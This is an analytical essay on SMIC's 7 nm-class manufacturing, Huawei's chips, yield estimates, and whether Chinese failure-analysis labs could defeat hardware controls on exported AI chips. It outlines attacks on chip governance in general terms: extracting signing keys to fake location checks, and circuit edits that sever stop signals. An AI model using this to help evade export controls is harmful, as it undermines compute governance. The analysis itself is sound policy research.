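# What SMIC's and Huawei's advanced chips show about China's ability to analyse foreign AI chips

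## The argument and the terms it uses

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is the largest contract chipmaker in China. Since the early 2020s it has made processors for the Chinese electronics company Huawei on what the industry calls a 7 nm-class process. It has done this without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuits onto silicon, because the only company that builds EUV machines, ASML of the Netherlands, has never had a licence to ship one to China. Chips of this class are hard to make in quantity. A speck of dirt or a break in a wire a few nanometres wide can ruin one, and engineers have to find such faults to prevent more of them. This work, called failure analysis, requires laboratories that can narrow a fault down to one wire or transistor among billions, cut through the chip at that spot and identify what went wrong.

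A government could point the same laboratories at somebody else's chips. The United States is close to passing a law on tracking the AI chips it exports, and some researchers propose chips that would not run at all without a valid licence. If Chinese engineers have learned to examine 7 nm-class silicon wire by wire in order to repair a manufacturing process, perhaps they could examine an American chip the same way in order to defeat its controls. The inference runs through five claims:

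1. SMIC made 7 nm-class chips in China.
2. The yield of those chips (the share that work) improved over time.
3. The improvement required failure analysis at the scale of 7 nm-class features.
4. People in China whom the state can call on did that analysis.
5. Their skill carries over to foreign AI chips with built-in controls.

Each later section tests one of these claims or a rival to it, and the claims need different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the first by buying a Huawei phone and putting its processor under an electron microscope. The second is harder to check because SMIC does not publish its yields, so outsiders have to estimate them. The third is an inference about engineering, and a factory can also raise its yield by buying better equipment, hiring experienced staff from elsewhere, or accepting chips it would once have thrown away. The fourth concerns people and places.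 The fifth looks like the weakest at first sight, because an engineer diagnosing a Huawei chip can ask Huawei for the design data (the circuit description, layout files and test patterns), while an engineer examining a foreign chip has none of it.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true, so each added claim makes it less likely to hold. An analyst who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a chance of about 59%. At 80% each, the figure drops to about 33%. The chance that China can analyse a foreign AI chip could well be higher than the chance that this argument holds, because Chinese memory-chip makers, universities, commercial reverse-engineering firms and military institutes might have the skill whatever happened at SMIC. If one of the five claims is false, that removes one reason for believing in the capability without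 weakening the others.

### Chips, dies, nodes and yield

A chip is a thin piece of silicon with microscopic switches, called transistors, on its surface and layers of metal wiring above them that join them into circuits. Factories build chips on round silicon wafers, usually 300 mm across, adding and etching away one patterned layer after another for weeks or months. They then saw the wafer into rectangles called dies. People loosely use "chip" to mean one die or several in a package. Nvidia's H100, an AI processor from 2022, has a main die of about eight square centimetres with 80 billion transistors. A wafer has room for roughly sixty of these dies.

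A process node is the name a manufacturer gives to one generation of its production process. Until the 1990s, the name tracked the length of the transistor's gate, the electrode that turns the transistor on and off. Since then, a smaller number has indicated only that a process is denser than the previous one. On the first process that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that leads the industry, sold as 7 nm, the gates repeat at intervals of a little over 50 nm and the most tightly packed wires at intervals of 40 nm. Intel called its process of similar density "10 nm" until 2021, when it renamed a version of it "Intel 7". So "7 nm-class" means only that a process has dimensions and density comparable to those of the process TSMC sold as 7 nm. SMIC calls its three generations of such a process N+1, N+2 and N+3.

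The node name is therefore a poor guide to what a laboratory must be able to see. Some features of a 7 nm-class chip, such as the upright silicon fins that form the body of each transistor, are less than 10 nm wide, while many wires in the upper layers are tens or hundreds of times wider. The demands on the laboratory depend on which feature has failed.

Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work to a stated specification. If thirty of the sixty dies work, the yield is 50%. The specification matters because designers put spare parts on large dies and sell the imperfect ones with the faulty parts switched off. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, and Nvidia sells its main version with 132 of them active. A wafer's yield can therefore be much higher if it includes every die fit for sale than if it includes only perfect ones. A large die is also more likely than a small one to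 have a defect, so a yield figure for a phone processor does not apply to a larger AI chip until someone has converted it into a defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

SMIC's yield is more interesting than most because the company lacks EUV machines. Those machines print with 13.5 nm light, while SMIC's older ones use 193 nm light, which cannot draw lines 40 nm apart in one exposure. SMIC has to split such a pattern into several rounds of printing and etching and align them to within a few nanometres. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips this way in 2018, so the method works, but every extra step adds another chance of ruining the die.

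### SMIC, Huawei and HiSilicon

SMIC, founded in Shanghai in 2000, is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other companies. State-backed investors hold large stakes in it. In December 2020, the US government put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations to which American firms may not sell controlled goods without a licence.

Huawei, founded in Shenzhen in 1987, sells telephone-network equipment, smartphones and, increasingly, AI computing systems. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs the Kirin processors in its phones and the Ascend chips in its AI systems. Other companies manufacture HiSilicon's chips, and TSMC made the most advanced ones until 2020. American rules announced in May of that year cut off this supply from September, and Huawei turned to SMIC.

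The division of labour between HiSilicon and SMIC matters for the fourth claim. HiSilicon has the design data for a Kirin or an Ascend, while SMIC knows how it processed the wafer. Working out why a die failed usually requires both kinds of information, so the skill, if it exists, may be spread across more than one site or company.

### What a governed accelerator is

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that AI models need. Most accelerators in use are graphics processors, or GPUs. A governed accelerator has built-in features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that report or restrict where it runs, who runs it or what they run on it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws together the results of a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers and describes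 several types of mechanism. Some would give an outside auditor a trustworthy account of how much computing a training run used, or of which chips took part in it. Another, offline licensing, would let a chip compute only while it holds a cryptographic licence.

In a common design for location verification, the manufacturer seals a secret key into each chip. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the reply comes back over fibre within one millisecond, the chip is at most about 100 km away. Detours and queues in real networks can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so an owner can fake a longer distance but not a shorter one.

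All of this depends on the key staying inside the chip. Someone who extracted the key could load it into a cheap computer beside the server in, say, Singapore, and that computer would respond promptly on behalf of a chip running in Shenzhen. Its signatures would be valid. The weakness is physical and lies in the transistors that store the key and the wires that carry it.

### What exists in December 2026

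The closest product on the market is Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that customers use to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 and says it now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at "neocloud" providers (younger companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States. The tool is free to customers, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays, much as in the scheme above.

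Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement, as Voltgrid News notes in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such methods can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre takes about a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back. This precision is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish neighbouring warehouses. Fleet Intelligence also only reports on chips and does not restrict their use, so it is one of the weaker forms of control that "governed" can cover.

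Most stronger mechanisms are still only proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by readiness, from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that those an international treaty would most need are the least mature. On-chip metering, in which the chip counts the operations it performs so that an inspector can tell how much training its owner has done, is classed as "requires R&D". The literature that Ansari reviewed contains no working prototype. One estimate in that literature is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough of the world's chips to have the feature.

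Ansari describes three ways of building such a meter, each of which would give an attacker a different target. The first scatters thousands of small security blocks over the die, each able to shut off part of the logic. At under 40,000 transistors a block, ten thousand blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. An attacker would have to disable many blocks, but no single protective barrier would enclose them. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure and routes the chip's traffic through it. This is easier to armour, but the whole scheme fails if that one point does. The third reuses performance counters already present in the H100. It is the cheapest, but Ansari rates it the weakest against a determined opponent because the counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them, so an attacker might not need a laboratory to get past it.

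The US Chip Security Act is the legal measure to watch. It is not in force as of 5 December 2026, but it is closer than it has ever been. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers were moving to add three China-related export measures to the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval they needed to be included in the bill, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

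The March text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, so the Act would not necessarily put anything new inside a chip. Commerce could choose periodic audits at the customer's site, for example, or location checks by timed signals. The text also limits the department to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, which favours inspectors and existing software over hardware nobody has built yet. The final wording may differ.

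People have disagreed about how much chip tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats that account from MIT Technology Review and adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The announcement of 30 November shows that Nvidia is willing to rely on location checks in software, but not whether anyone can make such checks work against a government that has physical possession of the chip.

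According to Faisal's summary, one of the two companion bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the Nvidia generation after the H100's, for at least 18 months. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to study one would then have to rely mainly on smuggled samples. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smuggling happens. The other bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. SMIC's yields depend on this sort of machinery.

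### Why failure-analysis laboratories matter

Most protections on a chip are designed to stop attackers who use software or open the case with ordinary tools. Staff at a failure-analysis laboratory, by contrast, routinely remove layers from finished chips, image the wiring underneath and measure single transistors by touching them with needles. Some also perform circuit edit, cutting or adding individual connections with a focused beam of ions. Designers use circuit edit to test a correction before paying for new masks, the stencils from which a factory prints a chip's layers. In principle, an attacker could use it to cut the wire that carries a stop signal to the rest of the chip.

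Designers of governed accelerators have to decide whether to plan for that opponent. O'Gara and colleagues think this may be necessary, and list protection against physical attack by well-resourced actors, possibly including states, as an open problem. Ansari separates commercial, non-state and nation-state adversaries and concludes that designers should aim for tamper evidence, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, rather than for a chip that nobody can tamper with. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's use of seals and inspections to monitor nuclear material.

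That standard requires an inspector who can examine the chip, which a treaty could arrange. Nobody inspects smuggled chips, so whoever holds them can destroy as many as it takes to learn how the mechanism works. What they gain depends heavily on the design. If each chip has its own key and the attack consists of extracting keys, they must repeat delicate work on every chip they want to unlock, which would take a very long time for ten thousand chips. If they instead find a flaw in the circuit that all the chips share, and software can exploit it, destroying a few samples may be enough to unlock the rest.

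## Establishing which chips were made in China, and on which process

Huawei does not disclose which process is used to make its phone processors, and SMIC has published no roadmap that lists its most advanced processes. Most of what outsiders know about these chips comes from laboratories that buy them and take them apart. The best known is TechInsights, a company in Ottawa that sells its findings to the chip industry. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has recently built a competing laboratory in Oregon.

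### How a laboratory identifies a chip

The laboratory starts by buying the product, preferably several copies, because units with the same name can contain different parts. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* that SemiAnalysis bought phones with Huawei's Kirin 9030 processor and found Samsung memory in some of the 16 GB models and memory from the Chinese firm CXMT in others. Analysts X-ray the package, remove the memory on top of the processor, and extract the processor die. They measure and photograph the die and look for markings. Designers and foundries often leave tiny names and part numbers in the metal, and the test structures near a die's edge can also help identify the foundry.

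Analysts need further evidence to establish which process the foundry used. They cut a slice of the chip thin enough for electrons to pass through and image it in a transmission electron microscope. They take slices in two perpendicular directions, one across the fins and one across the gates, because the wires in alternate layers run at right angles. In the images, they measure pitches, the distances at which features repeat. A pitch is a better guide than the width of one wire because analysts can average it over a long row of identical features.

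Ahmad and Wagner describe a slice that missed its target. It was meant for the graphics processor of the Kirin 9030 but showed a strange pattern, with three fins of one type beside five of another. X-ray mapping of the chemical elements in the slice revealed that the cut had landed on a neighbouring block of memory. Ahmad and Wagner treat their smallest measurements as approximate because each comes from only a few cuts.

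Several such measurements together can distinguish between foundries whose processes have the same label. On SMIC's N+2 and N+3, three wires of the second metal layer fit into the width of two gates. TSMC's N6, a later version of its 7 nm process, has one wire per gate. But TSMC has also used the three-to-two ratio on N7+ and other processes, so the analyst needs more than one dimension to match, and ideally the die markings too.

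Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that TechInsights can determine a chip's structures, materials and dimensions but cannot identify the machines that made it. Ahmad and Wagner can tell from the shape and spacing of the wires how many rounds of patterning a layer probably went through, but they decline to say whether any layer was printed with EUV light. The evidence that SMIC works without EUV therefore comes more from ASML's export record than from the chips. A teardown also can't reveal SMIC's yield, because every die in a shop-bought phone has passed its tests and the laboratory never sees the ones SMIC threw away.

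### From a bitcoin miner to a phone

The earliest chip in the record is a bitcoin-mining processor sold by a company called MinerVa, in which TechInsights found SMIC's N+1 process in July 2022. Clarke, in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights*, reports that TechInsights put N+1 in the 7 nm group because of the height of its standard cells, the small blocks of transistors from which designers assemble logic. But its gates, fins and wires were more widely spaced than on rival processes. Clarke also notes that the openly available documents left out the pitch of the M1 metal layer, one of the main numbers engineers use to classify a process. The "7 nm" label is therefore more debatable for N+1 than for later processes.

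A mining chip is also an easy first product. It repeats one small calculation across the whole die, and TechInsights considered it less sensitive than most chips to process variation. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* suggested that the design might be a step towards "a true 7nm process" with scaled-down logic and memory cells. Abt expected SMIC's production capacity to be very limited. MinerVa is good evidence that SMIC could print features of this size in 2022, but not that it could make a complicated processor.

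That evidence came in August 2023, when Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro phone. Its processor, the Kirin 9000s, has a die of 107 mm², according to TechInsights. The Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on its 5 nm process before the 2020 cutoff, measured 105 mm². TechInsights' measurements showed that the new chip was not old TSMC stock, despite the similar size. Its features were larger than those of any 5 nm process TechInsights had seen and smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process, and its gate, fin and lower metal pitches matched the 7 nm class. TechInsights attributed the die to SMIC from "various identifying features", which it did not list publicly, and named the process N+2. Unlike the miner, a phone processor combines many kinds of logic with large blocks of memory, all of which must work.

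Huawei used N+2 again for the Kirin 9010 and 9020. In May 2025 it launched a folding laptop with a new processor, the Kirin X90, which was rumoured to be made on a SMIC 5 nm process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) reported that the chip was made on N+2. TechInsights inferred that SMIC had probably not yet reached a 5 nm equivalent it could produce at scale. The identification of the X90's process was sound, but the inference about SMIC's progress was weaker, because a company can have a newer process nearly ready and still ship a product on the old one. Less than six months later Huawei was selling a phone with an N+3 processor.

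That processor was the Kirin 9030, in the Mate 80 series. Before anyone had opened it, observers guessed that it was made on a 5 nm, 6 nm or improved N+2 process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), published that December, identified the process as N+3, a scaled-down relative of SMIC's earlier 7 nm-class processes that was still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights itself had called N+3 a 5 nm process in June, so even specialists sometimes label a process before they have measured it. SemiAnalysis took apart the same family of processors in 2026, found a die of about 140 mm², and also identified the process as N+3. Because the two firms compete for customers and each would gain from finding a mistake in the other's work, their agreement is some evidence that the identification is correct.

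### How dense N+3 is

Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor that TSMC makes on N6. They report many of the dimensions for N+2, and some for N6, as percentage differences from N+3. The entries below for those dimensions were calculated from the percentages and could be off by a nanometre.

| Measurement | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
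| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Standard cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Pitch of lowest metal layer (M0) | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm |
| Pitch of next layer (M1) | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| Pitch of third layer (M2) | 42 nm | 40 nm | 40 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | about 93 million | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |

The transistor densities in the last row are calculated rather than counted. Ahmad and Wagner use the Bohr metric, named after an Intel engineer, which averages the densities that two standard circuits would have on the process, giving 60% of the weight to a small logic gate and 40% to a larger storage element called a scan flip-flop. The result depends mostly on gate pitch, which sets how wide a cell is, and on cell height. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's lead of about 5% comes from the difference in cell height (228 for N+3 and 240 for N6). The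 figure of 93 million for N+2 is calculated the same way, assuming that its cells are as many gates wide as those of N+3.

SMIC got the shorter cell partly by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor. On N6 the contact sits to one side, where it takes up room. SMIC's placement is a known technique that leaves less margin for error in positioning the contact.

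N+3 is generations behind Intel's 18A process, even though its M0 pitch of 32.5 nm is tighter than the 36 nm on Intel's latest laptop processors, which use 18A. The M0 pitch in the table is easy to misread because M0 only joins transistors within a cell, and because Intel has moved its power wiring to the back of the chip, which relieves crowding at the front. Ahmad and Wagner put the transistor density of N+3, measured by the Bohr metric, 38% below that of the densest version of 18A. They estimate that a future N+4 could reach about 138 million transistors per mm², level with the 5 nm process that TSMC was already selling in 2020.

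### What multi-patterning involves

The smallest pitch that a lens can print in one exposure is

p = 2 × k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k₁ is a measure of how well the rest of the process performs, which cannot fall below 0.25. For the best machines that use 193 nm light, NA is 1.35. That gives a limit of about 71 nm, and factories usually stay somewhat above it. The fifth to seventh metal layers of the Kirin 9030 have pitches of 80 to 82 nm, roughly where one would expect a single exposure to give out.

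For the 40 nm pitch of M2, the cross-sections fit a method called self-aligned double patterning:

1. The factory prints parallel ridges of a temporary material at a pitch of 80 nm.
2. It coats the wafer with a thin, even film that covers the tops and sides of the ridges.
3. It etches straight down until the film survives only on the sides.
4. It dissolves the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge stood, so the walls have a pitch of 40 nm.
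5. It etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.
6. It prints and etches again, once or several times, to cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Quadruple patterning uses the walls from step 4 as new ridges and repeats steps 2 to 4, which halves the pitch again. A starting pitch of 130 nm becomes 65 nm and then 32.5 nm, the pitch of M0. Ahmad and Wagner reconstruct the transistor fins in the same way, from ridges at 128 nm to fins at 32 nm. According to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*, SMIC exposes some layers up to four times. In the method above, "quadruple" refers to the four lines made from each printed ridge, and the extra exposures come from the cuts.

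Each stage can ruin a die in its own ways. If the ridges are 2 nm too wide, the walls on either side of a ridge are 2 nm too far apart, and the gap to the next ridge's walls is 2 nm too small. Gaps that should be equal then differ by 4 nm, and a second round of patterning passes the error on. The M0 wires in the Kirin 9030 are 21.5 to 24 nm wide at a pitch of 32.5 nm, so a 4 nm error is a large part of the roughly 10 nm between neighbouring wires.

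The cuts must also be placed accurately, because one that is too far off can sever the wrong wire or leave two wires joined. According to heise online, the ASML machine approved for sale to China aligns one exposure with another to within 1.6 nm, while ASML's newest model of the same type, which it may not sell there, achieves less than 1 nm. If two cuts each miss the same underlying pattern by 1.6 nm, independently and at random, the typical error between them is about 2.3 nm.

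Multi-patterning also adds steps, and a particle can settle on the wafer during every coating, etch and clean. If it added thirty steps and each one spoiled 1% of the dies, only 74% would survive those steps, before counting any other cause of failure. SMIC keeps the real numbers secret, but nobody disputes that extra steps lower yield. James, in *China’s SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, expects multi-patterning to take SMIC more time and probably lower its yield. N+3's fins are also more fragile than N6's because they are taller and thinner, about 9.5 times as high as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times.

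### The stacked Kirin of autumn 2026

Huawei's newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, introduced in September 2026, departs from this pattern. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) describes a design that stacks two layers of silicon. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news site's report, gives measurements from Kurnal Insights, a group that photographs dies. Both dies measure 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or about 121 mm² each.

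Geekerwan, a technology video channel, had a laboratory cut open a Kirin 9050 Pro. Bùi, summarising the result in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes a computing die made on N+3 and bonded copper to copper to a die made on N+2, which holds cache memory and input and output circuits. About 80,000 vertical connections link the stack to the base of the package. An outside commentator cited by 凤凰网 inferred the same two processes from the photographs, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed them. This attribution is plausible but less secure than the one for the Kirin 9030, which rests on published pitch measurements from a professional laboratory.

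Huawei claims a 55% increase in transistor density at the same process node, as Li (2026) notes in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*. By Huawei's count, density rose from 155 million transistors per mm² in the Kirin 9030 Pro to 238 million. Huawei counts the transistors in two stacked dies but divides by the area of one footprint, so each die averages 119 million per mm². The 155 million figure is also well above the 113.4 million that Ahmad and Wagner calculate for N+3, so Huawei is evidently not using the Bohr metric. The increase is a real achievement in bonding and design, but it is not evidence that SMIC can print finer features than it could in 2025.

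### Which AI chips SMIC made

Huawei's AI chips are weaker evidence about Chinese manufacturing than its phones are. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* records that TSMC made the first of them, the Ascend 910, on its N7+ process. The maker of its successor, the 910B, is less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* says that SMIC is believed to have made the computing die on its N+1 process. But TrendForce summarises a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, whose sources said that TSMC had made more than two million 910B dies and that Huawei had them all. The two accounts can both be true if Huawei had two suppliers, so the name "910B" on a package does not reveal who made the die inside.

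The Ascend 910C combines two such dies, so two million would make a million chips. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights opened several 910Cs and concluded that TSMC had made the dies. Notebookcheck reports that Huawei got around the 2020 cutoff by using a shell company to obtain enough dies for nearly three million Ascend chips. That many 910Cs would need almost six million dies, about three times the CSIS figure, so the article may have counted dies as chips.

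Even if the lower figure is correct, Huawei's sales numbers can't be used as evidence about SMIC. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and a stock of two million TSMC dies could have supplied all of them. Some of the chips may well have contained SMIC dies, but the total doesn't show how many. The episode also shows that an export ban is a poor reason to assume that a Huawei chip was made in China.

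SMIC probably makes the Ascend 950, Huawei's main AI chip of 2026. Epoch AI thinks its computing dies are made on SMIC's N+3 process, and expects Huawei to depend on SMIC far more for the 950 than for the 910C. The dies are about 400 mm², compared with about 665 mm² in the 910C, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that Huawei designed the chip around SMIC's yields. The change in size also means that Huawei cannot be making the 950 from its old TSMC-made 910B dies. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is about 1.07 million chips of the 950 family and 430,000 of the 910C.

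However, nobody appears to have published a cross-section of a 950. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) used software to study a working one. They timed how long each core took to read the same memory addresses, and the cores fell into two groups, one for each die. Timing can map a chip without opening it, but it cannot identify the foundry.

TechInsights's *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepted that N+3 works for phones but predicted that low yields on larger dies would make it unviable for data-centre chips. According to Epoch AI, the first version of the 950 was already in mass production when TechInsights published this in March. That does not quite refute the prediction, because Huawei may be shipping the chip at a yield too low for any ordinary business to accept.

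Some packages combine dies made in different countries. TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) describes an enthusiast's teardown of a Huawei server processor that reportedly contains computing dies made on TSMC's 5 nm process and an input-output die made by SMIC, possibly at 14 nm. Someone who examined only the input-output die would correctly identify SMIC as its maker but would not learn who made the computing dies, which are harder to manufacture.

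The reliable evidence that SMIC made 7 nm-class chips in China comes from the MinerVa miner, the Kirin 9000s, the Kirin X90 and the Kirin 9030. The Kirin 9050 Pro and the Ascend 950 very likely belong with them, but each still needs published measurements. The original Ascend 910 and the 910Cs that TechInsights opened are evidence of Taiwanese manufacturing. A 910B or any other 910C can serve as evidence only once somebody has identified its dies.

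### A second manufacturer

SMIC may not remain the only Chinese foundry with such a process. Dawn carries a Reuters report that Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has developed 7 nm technology. Three unnamed sources said that Huawei had collaborated on it, but Reuters could not determine how Hua Hong had managed it. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* considers it plausible that Hua Hong is adopting SMIC's process. Ahmad and Wagner state that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. They cite no source for this, and SMIC would have an obvious reason to resist, since it would be training a competitor.

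If they are right, identifying Chinese chips will become harder. Two foundries running the same licensed process would produce nearly the same pitches and cell heights, so analysts would have to tell their chips apart by die markings and small differences in materials. Hua Hong would also have to raise the yield on its own machines. A licence can provide the recipe and a list of known faults, but Hua Hong's staff would still have to find the particles and misalignments specific to their factory.

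## Converting reported yields into defect densities

SMIC publishes its revenue, profit and capacity utilisation, but not its yields, and the published figures are not much help in estimating them. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but a wafer counts towards that percentage even if none of its dies work. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the unexpectedly strong growth to demand for products such as power-management chips, speciality memory and controllers, few of which need a 7 nm-class process. Morgan Stanley expected profit margins to widen as yields rose, according to *Morgan Stanley upgrades SMIC on rising demand for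 China-made AI chips* (2025), but SMIC has since raised its prices, which also widens margins.

Outsiders therefore depend on leaks, forecasts and rumours.

### The reported figures

The oldest claims concern the Kirin 9000s, a phone processor released in August 2023. Some commentators put its yield at 10%, which Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, dismissed as nonsense. Their contacts in China had told them that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per cm², roughly twice the level of TSMC's N5 and N6. They also pointed out that the transistors and lower wires in TechInsights' images looked regular, and cited posts on Chinese forums suggesting that one Huawei phone performed much like another. Similar performance is some evidence of a good yield, because a manufacturer short of good dies can relax its speed and power limits to pass more of them, and its phones then vary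 more. But neither observation rules out a low yield, since every die that TechInsights photographed had already passed its tests, and a company willing to discard most of its dies could sell very uniform phones.

US officials were sceptical but gave no yield figure. Wccftech quotes one as saying that "neither the performance nor yields may match the market of the device". Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* identifies the official as Kendler of the Commerce Department and objects that Huawei was planning to sell tens of millions of the phones.

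The yield figures for the Ascend chips come from press reports. In 2024 Chosun Biz, a Korean business daily, gave a yield of 20% for the 910B. For *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware ran the Korean text through several translators, which disagreed on whether the other 80% were unusable or just imperfect. Potkin's Reuters report that November, *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025*, cites one person briefed on the results for the 910C. The most quoted claim is from the Financial Times, which reported in February 2025 that the yield had doubled in a year and that the Ascend line had made a profit for the first time. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) summarises that report. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* attributes the figure to industry sources and names the process as N+2. Later in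 the year Morgan Stanley made a more pessimistic forecast, which Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* takes from a snippet posted on social media.

Packaging, which joins two dies and their memory into a 910C, has a separate yield. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* takes its packaging yield figure from CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which again cites industry sources.

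Reported yields differ most for SMIC's rumoured 5 nm-class process, later known as N+3. In spring 2025 Chosun Biz published a low forecast by an analyst at the Korean broker Kiwoom Securities, which SemiWiki carries in translation. A few months later a tipster on Weibo gave a figure twice as high. Sohail reports in *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* that a rival leaker, citing a source in China, accused the tipster of making it up. Huawei did not release a phone with an N+3 chip until that November, so neither figure can describe a product then on sale.

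| Date | Product | Reported yield | Source | How the source could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Kirin 9000s | 10% | Commentators, via Patel and colleagues | Unknown |
| September 2023 | N+2 in general | 0.14 defects per cm² | Patel and colleagues | Remarks from contacts in China |
| 2023 | Kirin 9000s | 80% | Andrew Lu, via TrendForce | Lu assumed it |
| 2024 | Ascend 910B | 20% | Chosun Biz, via Tom's Hardware | Unknown |
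| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | About 50% | Potkin | People familiar with the matter |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | About 20% | Potkin | One person briefed on the results |
| February 2025 | Ascend 910C | Nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier | Financial Times, via TrendForce | Industry sources |
| March 2025 | Ascend 910C, packaging only | About 75% | CSIS, via Tom's Hardware | Industry sources |
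| April 2025 | SMIC "5 nm" | About 30% | Chosun Biz, via SemiWiki | Broker's forecast |
| Mid-2025 | SMIC "5 nm" | 60–70% | Weibo tipster, via Sohail | Unknown |
| 2025 | Ascend 910B | 30% in 2025, 70% by 2027 | Morgan Stanley, via Zafar | Bank's forecast |

The claims about the 910B, a real product, also conflict. Newspapers put its 2024 yield at either 20% or 50%, and Morgan Stanley then expected 30% for 2025. No row in the table dates from 2026. Ahmad and Wagner took apart the Kirin 9030 this year and judged N+3 less mature than TSMC's N6, but they published no yield for it.

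### From a yield to a defect density

Suppose fatal defects land on a wafer at random, independently of one another, at an average of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then has A × D of them on average, and the chance that it has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

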